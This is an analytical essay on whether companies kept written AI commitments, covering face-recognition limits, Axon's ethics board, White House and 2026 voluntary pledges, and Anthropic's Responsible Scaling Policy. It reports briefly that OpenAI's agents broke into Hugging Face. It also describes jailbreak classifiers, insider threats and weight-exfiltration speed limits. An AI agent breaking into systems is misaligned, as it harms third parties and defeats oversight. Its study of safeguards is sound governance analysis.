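In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software, including Microsoft's and IBM's, that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. The worst product misclassified almost 35% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Classifying gender is a different task from identifying someone, but the gap embarrassed the companies. The same year the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, to compare members of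 Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. It wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold for a match and that police should choose a stricter one.

Lawmakers had also begun to restrict face recognition. San Francisco banned its agencies from using it in May 2019, and California passed a three-year ban on using it in police body cameras that autumn. In May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their announcements on 8, 10 and 11 June, during protests across the United States. None of the three had just changed its AI principles, so the protests explain the timing much better than the principles.

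### How Microsoft turned a value into a rule

Microsoft had published six principles for face recognition in December 2018. Most were too broad to break easily, such as striving to treat all people fairly. The principle on surveillance was more definite, committing Microsoft not to deploy the technology where it believed this would put people's democratic freedoms at risk. Microsoft itself would judge that risk, but its managers now had to consider it for each sale.

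By April 2019, Microsoft had decided at least three times whether to sell face recognition to a particular customer. Its president, Brad Smith, described some of these cases at a Stanford conference that month. A California police agency wanted the technology in officers' cars and body cameras. It planned to check everyone it pulled over, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft has turned down California agency and foreign government contracts*. The Star's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* (2019) reports that Microsoft refused because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men, so officers would have held innocent women and minorities for questioning more often. Microsoft also declined to install the technology in the capital of a country that the non-profit Freedom House rates as not free, because it feared for freedom of assembly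 there. But it sold the technology to an American prison, which Weiss (2019) describes as a more self-contained environment.

These refusals came a year before the Floyd protests, and they are decent evidence that Microsoft applied its principles to real customers. But Microsoft was already under pressure from the accuracy studies, and the public knows about these cases only because Brad Smith chose to mention them. He didn't name the agency, and nobody outside the company could compare the refusals with the sales it approved.

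The June 2020 pledge replaced some of that judgment with a rule. Brad Smith said Microsoft would not sell face recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). A salesperson can follow this rule without working out what democratic freedom requires. Microsoft probably gave up few sales at first, since Smith said it was not then selling the technology to any police department in the country. The pledge also left out foreign police forces and did not clearly cover federal agencies. Within days, the ACLU released emails showing that Microsoft had pitched face recognition to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018.

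In June 2022 Microsoft published its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook for its product teams. The standard requires a team to assess a system's likely effects on people and to show that the system solves the problem it is meant to solve. Microsoft's face service included a feature meant to infer people's emotions from their expressions. Experts disagree about how to define emotions and whether expressions reveal them reliably across cultures, so the feature was hard to justify under the second requirement. Microsoft retired it, along with features that guessed age, gender, hair and make-up, closing them to new customers immediately and giving existing customers a year to stop using them.

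Customers who wanted to identify people now had to apply and state a purpose that fit one of Microsoft's allowed uses. An employee therefore had to read each application and could reject it. In four years the company had moved from stating a general value to deciding on particular sales, then to setting a rule about police customers, and finally to requiring approval for every new customer.

The 2022 changes are better evidence that a written standard had influence than the 2020 pledge is. Microsoft took features away from paying customers two years after the protests, and it could cite the requirement they failed. But it never published how much revenue it lost, and the European Union was already drafting a law with rules on emotion recognition. The same managers may also have decided on the standard and the retirements together. Any developer who called the service could confirm that the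 emotion feature was gone, but outsiders couldn't see which applications Microsoft approved.

### Amazon's moratorium and its exact scope

Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition on 10 June 2020. It said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Congress didn't pass any, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice.

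The limit in Amazon's service terms is narrower than the announcement. It applies to police departments that use Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Police may still use the feature to find missing people, and may use Rekognition's other features, such as detecting objects in a video. Early in 2024, a Justice Department list of AI projects included an FBI plan to use Rekognition to search seized images for things like weapons. Amazon said its moratorium covered only face comparison. That was consistent with the terms, but someone who remembered only the 2020 headlines could reasonably have thought Amazon had broken its word.

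The moratorium cost Amazon very little in direct sales. Its best-known police customer, the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, had been paying a few dollars a month. The larger loss was the chance to become the standard supplier to thousands of police departments, the value of which is hard to estimate. Amazon was poorly placed to check compliance before the moratorium. Andy Jassy, who then ran its cloud business, said in a television interview early in 2020 that he didn't think the company knew how many police departments used the technology. Amazon can close the accounts of customers it catches breaking the moratorium, but a contractor could run searches for the police, and no outside body inspects the accounts.

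Amazon had defended police use of Rekognition for two years, against objections from the ACLU, some of its shareholders and its own employees. Since it had no earlier written limit on such sales, the moratorium resulted from outside pressure. After May 2021 the written terms may have had more effect of their own, because Amazon would have had to announce that it was resuming sales to police.

### What IBM meant by "general-purpose"

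IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress on 8 June 2020 that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. He said IBM opposed using any technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. Unlike Microsoft and Amazon, IBM didn't tie its decision to a future law or an end date, and many people took this to mean it was leaving face recognition altogether.

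In August 2023 The Verge and the non-profit newsroom Liberty Investigates revealed that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office to build a platform that would match fingerprints and, later, photographs of faces for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment. The platform would compare suspects with a database of fingerprints and photographs, and could not accept video, which a government would normally need to pick out faces in a crowd.

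That explanation fits the wording of the 2020 text. A system built for one government department is not a general-purpose product, and searching for a suspect's photograph is much more limited than scanning a street. However, IBM had not defined "general-purpose" precisely enough for anyone to predict this contract. Comparing one suspect with a large database can also produce false matches, which Buolamwini and Gebru's work had led people to worry about. Campaigners at Amnesty International and elsewhere thought the contract broke the spirit of the promise.

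IBM's face recognition business was small in 2020, so leaving it cost the company little. Krishna's letter was also part of a wider appeal for police reform. Turning down the Home Office contract would have been a far more expensive test of the policy. No outsider had a right to check how IBM interpreted the policy's wording, and the public learned of the contract from journalists.

### Axon's ethics board

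Axon, formerly Taser, set up an outside AI ethics board in 2018. Its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, was then calling face recognition too promising to ignore. IAPP's *Advocates urge Axon to abandon facial recognition consideration* reports that 42 civil rights, technology and privacy groups wrote to the company demanding that it rule out face recognition.

Axon's ethics board had 11 members, including lawyers, technologists and former police chiefs. Axon paid each of them $5,000 a year and offered another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Members signed limited confidentiality agreements about unreleased products. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), they could advise the company but not approve or veto a product. Axon's main written promises to them were about procedure, including a commitment to consult them early. The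 board had time to question engineers and work through possible uses, unlike Google's advisory council, which lasted nine days.

In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products for the cameras or for Axon's online evidence system. Rick Smith replied that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time," as quoted in *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). He also said research would continue. This was less than the board had requested, because Axon could still develop the technology, and the words "at this time" left it free to reverse its decision at any time. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed this out at once and called for laws instead.

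The decision could still have meant missing out on revenue. Axon sells police forces software subscriptions as well as cameras, and NPR's *Body camera maker weighs adding facial recognition technology* (2018) noted that real-time face recognition could bring in profitable, recurring revenue. But Axon wasn't giving up an existing product, and no staff were working on adding face matching to one. Its main rival, Motorola Solutions, didn't offer the feature for spotting people in public either, and told the Associated Press in 2025 that it had abstained because of its own ethical principles. Motorola made the same choice without Axon's board, so the board was probably not the only thing holding Axon back. Public hostility and the technology's weak performance on moving cameras may have been enough to deter it.

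### The Taser drone and the end of the board

The board was less successful in 2022. After more than a year of discussion, it voted 8–4 against even a small trial in which police would have used drones carrying Tasers only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced a different plan, to place such drones in schools and other public places and connect them to surveillance cameras.

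Axon broke a specific promise when it announced its plan for Taser-armed drones without consulting its ethics board. The board's operating principles required consultation, and Barry Friedman, its former chair, said in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged Rick Smith not to announce the plan without it. Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they still counted the absence of face recognition from Axon's products as one of their achievements.

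Axon halted the drone project the same day, according to *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022). The members' joint resignation stopped the project in one day after their vote had failed to, but they could resign only once. By April 2023 Axon was again describing robots with "less-lethal" equipment as a long-term opportunity, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. It had not shipped any Taser drones. The Markup found that Axon had replaced the board with an advisory council led by one of its executive vice-presidents, and that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. The new council had no public reports there.

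### The Edmonton trial

On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. About 50 officers took part. The software searched for 6,341 people whom police had marked as, for instance, violent or likely to escape, and another 724 with serious criminal warrants. Trained staff reviewed any matches later, and officers on the street didn't learn of them.

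In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025), Rick Smith called the trial early field research, "not a launch." He argued that the technology had become much more accurate and that testing outside the United States would show what safeguards it needed. The trial is consistent with Axon's 2019 wording, since a field trial isn't necessarily a commercial product, but it is less consistent with the conditions the old board had set.

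| What the board wanted in 2019 | What happened in Edmonton |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy, equal across races and genders | Axon reported better accuracy but acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can affect darker-skinned people more |
| A public debate before any police force adopts the technology | The police commission, a civilian oversight body, reviewed the plan in September and had no objections; the public announcement came the day before the trial |
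| Evidence of benefits before development | Axon and the police intended to gather evidence during the trial |
| No product that police can fully customise | Police chose the watch list, although people had to review every match |

Equal accuracy matters because even a very small error rate can produce many false matches. Suppose the cameras scan 5,000 faces a day and the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. The software compares each face with the 7,065 people on the list, so someone who isn't on it has about a 0.7% chance of a false match, which makes roughly 35 false matches a day. Edmonton has about a million residents, so if everyone on the list lives there and meets the police as often as anyone else, the cameras would also scan about 35 people a day who are on it. Even if the software recognised all of them, about half of its matches would be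 wrong. If the error rate were twice as high for dark-skinned people, their chance of a false match would be about 1.4%.

Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot was a good idea in principle, but Axon should publish its evaluations and let legislators debate the technology first. The board that might have pressed Axon on this internally no longer existed. Rick Smith said the company had drawn on the new council's insights, but he did not say what the council had advised.

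Canadian regulators had more formal authority than either board, but they too became involved late. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the required assessment on 2 December and warned that she had not approved the trial. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but didn't need her permission. CBC News later obtained documents identifying Corsight AI as the software's supplier, which Axon had declined to name. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that a fault had also stopped the matching for a week and that the police had asked to extend the trial into January. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the commissioner was still reviewing the project, and the police commission's chair expected the police to report on the trial before going further. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton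 Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto lab, called the project probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

Axon has since announced the Body 5, a camera it advertises as having 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, with room for future AI features (Axon, 2026). Axon does not list face recognition among the camera's features.

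## The voluntary commitments made to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made essentially the same eight promises about AI safety to President Biden's administration, and researchers later scored all 16 companies against one list. Outsiders had no common standard for comparing the limits that Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Axon set on face recognition, because each company wrote its own.

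### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They committed to:

1. attack their own models before major releases to find dangerous behaviour, using both staff and outside experts (red-teaming);
2. work towards sharing information about risks with governments and other companies;
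3. protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and all a thief would need to run a copy;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses, for instance through bounties;
5. develop watermarks or similar methods to show that AI made a sound or image;
6. publish their models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
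8. develop AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer, and support public education about it.

The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the fact sheet for the first round, said the administration was also preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

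The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released, and it named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the existing models that a new one had to exceed. A company could sign it without taking on any obligations for the products it was already selling. A company some way behind the leaders could also have released several new models before the commitments applied to any of them. For the September signatories, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model, which made the commitments much harder to avoid.

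### How the researchers scored them

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from their wording, and scored 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 judgments. A company earned a point only if evidence it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest.

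The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

OpenAI's score shows how the method works.

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | Average of all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Securing model weights | 2 of 3 | 17% |
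| Rewarding outside reports | 2 of 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's problems | 2 of 3 | 35% |
| Total | 25 of 30 (83%) | 53% |

OpenAI lost one point because the researchers found no evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee stealing a model. It lost two on public reporting: it listed forbidden uses of its models but not appropriate ones, and its report on the o1 model described safety problems without fully describing the model's limitations. It had a Safety and Security Committee but didn't mention a trust and safety team, which the text names. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers thought its stated purpose was too narrow to count as helping citizens understand the technology. A more generous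 scorer might have awarded one or two of these points.

Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, affects a company's score more than bounties, with two. If each of the eight commitments counted equally instead, OpenAI would score 85%, but the average for all 16 companies would fall to 49%.

### What the scores measure

The study measures what companies disclosed, which can differ a lot from what they did. Only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because it didn't show that they covered the risks named in the commitment. IBM paid another company to red-team its Granite models and also got no point, because it gave no details of how the work was done. Cohere earned the same point by taking part in a public red-teaming contest. The scores don't show whether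 IBM's testing was more thorough than Cohere's or much worse.

This problem is most serious for model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks for its own practices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three. Google received no point for cybersecurity because it had published nothing about protecting the weights of its Gemini models, though it probably does protect them. A company also has a good reason not to describe its defences in detail. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably reveal more without helping thieves. That seems right, since saying that an insider-threat programme exists gives away very little.

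Some of the commitments didn't fit every company that signed them. As far as the researchers knew, Palantir did not build frontier models, so it had no frontier model weights to protect. The 17% average for the commitment on securing weights counts Palantir as a zero. The study's detailed tables give it full marks by default, which raises the average to 23%, but neither score measures Palantir's security.

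Eight of the 16 companies received all four watermarking points automatically because they had no flagship model that produced sound or images. Those 32 points are an eighth of all the points awarded in the study. Without them and the questions they were awarded for, the overall average would be 50%. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average on watermarking was still about 84%, the highest for any commitment. Six of these companies helped write the standards they followed, as members of the steering committee of an industry group that sets standards for labelling AI-generated content.

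Even a practice that a company has clearly documented may be older than its promise. To help find evidence, the researchers asked an AI search tool what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, at least six months before anyone signed. Two of Meta's 20 points rest on documents from 2022 about work it was already doing before it signed, a climate partnership with Carnegie Mellon University and a free course in deep learning.

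The study has no earlier scores for the same companies and no comparison group of companies that didn't sign, so it can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, and it doesn't claim to. It recommends that signatories publish a report after six months, partly to clarify whether they are doing anything they would not have done otherwise.

### Early signatories and vague promises

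The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The first group's extra time is unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments better fit the first group's existing business.

The figures for individual companies support this. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They had the six highest scores, averaging 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. If signing early had made companies more careful, Inflection should have benefited too, though one small company is weak evidence. The gap looks more like the selection problem in the earlier safety pledge example, where the firms that signed were already careful. Forum members also earned points for membership itself on two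 indicators about sharing information, but this explains less than 7 points of the 34-point gap between members and the other ten companies.

The wording of a commitment had a less consistent effect. The seventh commitment is the vaguest, since companies "commit generally" to advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and empowering their trust and safety teams. Twelve of the 16 companies earned the point for safety research, 11 for children and 10 for privacy. Companies scored lower on some much more precise promises. Only four had set up a bounty or contest for finding weaknesses in AI, and only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme.

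Vague promises may be easier to satisfy, but companies often failed to meet two of them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Yet all 16 met the quite precise requirement to report what their models can do, presumably because such reports also serve as advertising.

Vague wording has a clearer effect on the scorers. A promise to protect children could mean either stopping a model from producing abusive images or keeping young children away from chatbots. The researchers gave Meta the point for its partnerships with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation. They refused to count Adobe's research on fairness as safety research. Other scorers could reasonably have decided both cases differently. The two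 scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 items, nearly a quarter, and ambiguous wording was one of the main reasons. If two people who have studied the text closely can't agree on whether a company kept its word, a customer or journalist will struggle to tell when it hasn't.

### The companies' own reports

On the first anniversary of the July commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the original seven signatories what they had done. All except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies gave evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and public reporting. The later scores mostly match these findings, although they are based on published documents rather than companies' replies.

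Half of the 16 signatories have published accounts of what they have done under the commitments, and the researchers disputed some of their claims. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers credited this under public reporting instead, because they thought sharing information about risks meant telling governments or other companies something the public didn't already know. Meta still earned points for sharing with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, but didn't make clear that it covered the company's own AI systems.

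Meta's reading has some basis in the text, which only committed companies to "work toward" sharing information and did not require that information to be confidential. The larger problem is that each company decided for itself whether it had done enough, much as members of Responsible Care once did.

Anthropic did better by publishing a page that lists its commitments and links each one to the actions it says it has taken. The page doesn't prove that the actions were adequate, but it gives critics specific claims to check. The other signatories could easily do the same.

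### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a new agreement with President Trump. All but xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had also signed in 2023 but did not join the new agreement.

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities mainly covers how companies supervise their models. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the board. The controls should track a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the staff responsible must have enough authority to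 stop models from hacking into systems. That wording reflects the events of the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. As Duball notes, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers and would be an obvious choice to police broken promises.

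People disagreed about how much the agreement was worth. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but said it left some questions unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start.

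The commitments could still become law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. But Trump continued to oppose federal AI legislation, and Congress was deadlocked.

The September text gave no dates. The government's AI task force then met the six companies, and on 3 December the White House published deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

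- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these dates had passed by early December, so it was too soon to say whether anyone had complied. The promises were still voluntary, and none of the deadlines covered the auditors' work itself.

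### What the new agreement fixes

The dates are an improvement. In 2023, a company that had promised to "work toward" something could always say it was still working, whereas by 1 January 2027 a company either will have hired an auditor or it won't. The new agreement also fits its signatories better. Five of the six build frontier models, and Nvidia, the chip maker, has models of its own, so no signatory should earn credit for a promise that doesn't apply to it, as half the companies did on watermarking.

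The most important addition is the auditor. The 2023 commitments called for outside experts to help with red-teaming but didn't assign any outsider to check whether companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues considered this a key flaw. An auditor with access to internal records could check things that public documents don't show, such as whether Google protects its model weights or whether managers overruled a safety team before a release. The board committee also matters because directors can delay a launch, a power that safety teams usually lack.

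The companies will hire the auditors themselves, and so far none of the promises with deadlines requires them to publish what the auditors find. The companies also set their own minimum standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company meets its standards even if they are too low to prevent harm. Something similar may have happened in Responsible Care, whose audits checked management systems and had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents.

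A company could meet all three December deadlines by giving some employees a new title, signing a contract and publishing a timetable, without changing how it builds or releases a model. The first deadline may be especially easy to meet, since Wang and colleagues had already credited Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI with internal red-teaming by the end of 2024. The January promise on board oversight is even weaker, because a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting doesn't break its promise by not holding one.

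If the companies do become more careful, it will also be hard to tell how much of the change is due to the agreement. They signed it a few months after the attack on Hugging Face, while lawsuits were under way and legislators in several states were writing AI rules, and any of these might have led them to hire auditors anyway. An auditor's finding that delayed a profitable release would be better evidence of the agreement's effect, particularly at a company that had no comparable outside check before September 2026. The public would probably learn of such a finding only if the company disclosed it or somebody leaked it.

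## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 promised to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, but didn't commit to any particular response if they found it. Two months later one of them, Anthropic, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it named dangerous abilities in advance and promised to stop work if its safeguards weren't ready for them.

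### How the 2023 policy worked

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program was at ASL-1, and Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

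The policy then worked in three steps.

1. Anthropic would test its models for signs of ASL-3 abilities while training them.
2. Before training an ASL-3 model, it would make its security strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights. Before releasing one, it would have experts attack the model until they were satisfied that it posed no risk of catastrophe.
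3. If it could build such a model before it could meet those requirements, it would pause training or delay the release.

The tests were supposed to leave a margin for error. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute," which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, with tests strict enough that a model that passed would need six times as much effective compute before it could become dangerous. If a model passed at 100 units, the next test would come at 400, before the model could become dangerous at 600.

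In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic called its promise to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic also rejected the most obvious excuse for breaking that promise. A footnote in the 2023 text said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new policies, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes one narrow exception: Anthropic could loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

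Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels undefined because no such models existed. It promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model.

### Imitators and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging both. That is plausible, but others were also pressing for such policies. The testing organisation ARC Evals, now called METR, was developing the general idea and advised Anthropic on its version, and the British government was asking developers for similar policies.

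Later in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it what level of risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level, which in effect turned Anthropic's voluntary commitment to pause into an international one.

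Several signatories missed the deadline, and the Seoul text set no penalty for doing so. xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and finished its framework that August. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), was still urging the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish full frameworks. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks in March 2026, including Anthropic, so at least four of the original 16 signatories had none a year after the deadline.

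### The lapses Anthropic admitted

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the tasks listed for testing autonomy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an update. In one area, it had not designed its tests with the sixfold margin. And it had run some tests without basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The last lapse was the most serious, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that each lapse had created minimal risk at most.

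These admissions are decent evidence that people at Anthropic were comparing its conduct with the policy. An organisation that wanted to keep its policy separate from its daily work would have avoided that comparison. However, Anthropic responded to two of the lapses by relaxing the rule it had broken. It extended the testing interval from three months to six because rushed tests were worse, and it dropped the fixed margin because nobody could calculate it with confidence.

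### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 that it had applied the policy's ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

By then the relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had this ability. It described the safeguards as a precaution and noted that the policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed.

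Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a model was well short of a threshold, or else treat the model as though it had crossed it. Uncertainty was enough to make the safeguards compulsory. This is better than waiting for proof of danger, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the evidence was good enough.

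Anthropic added two kinds of protection:

- Against misuse, it installed classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous weapons information as it appears. It was mainly worried about "universal jailbreaks," tricks that reliably get past a model's safeguards on a whole subject. It also paid outsiders to find such tricks, and it ran slower checks on conversations afterwards.
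- Against theft, it used more than 100 security controls. One required two people to approve access to the weights. Another, which was less common, limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them.

The speed limit works because model weights are very large files. If a model's weights took up one terabyte, a thief could copy them out in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits a second. The slower speed would give the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them.

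The classifiers needed extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic expected the security standard to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. But the company later said it had met the standard "at reasonable costs," and it released Opus 4 with the safeguards already in place, so the episode didn't test the promise to pause.

The timing of the safeguards suggests that the policy's text prompted them, though a cautious company might have added them anyway. Anthropic published plans for ASL-3 safeguards, including the classifiers, in October 2024, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says it began putting the standard in place before any model required it. A company usually has little reason to spend months preparing for a rule it intends to ignore. The safeguards also closely followed the policy's definition of the danger. They covered weapons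 capable of mass killing and left other kinds of misuse to the existing measures, whereas general caution might have produced something broader and weaker.

Anthropic was already worried about biological weapons when it wrote the policy, and it might have built the classifiers anyway. It says that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers, which could mean either that they copied Anthropic or that a sensible developer would have built them regardless. Anthropic also says the policy gave it an incentive to build stronger safeguards. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable because many teams had to cooperate, and a published requirement gives a safety team something to cite when another team would rather launch. On balance, the written policy probably led Anthropic to build stronger safeguards, and to build them sooner, than it otherwise would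 have.

### Rules that changed just before they applied

Anthropic altered two relevant rules in the eight weeks before it activated the safeguards.

On 31 March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the same update it described two more advanced thresholds, which was part of what it had promised in 2023, but it had still not said what ASL-4 safeguards would consist of. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the original promise, since it had never determined that Opus 4 reached the threshold. Anthropic had already dropped that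 promise by the time Opus 4 came out.

The second change came on 14 May, eight days before the announcement. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (roughly, skilled employees working for a foreign government) from the threats it covered. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders, the employees best placed to steal model weights. It defined them as people who have standing access to the systems that handle the weights or can request temporary access.

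Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely through a jailbreak than a theft by one of a few employees. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it when it rewrote the standard in October 2024. Because it waited until the standard was about to apply, outsiders can't tell whether it had changed its mind about the threat or found that it couldn't meet the old version in time.

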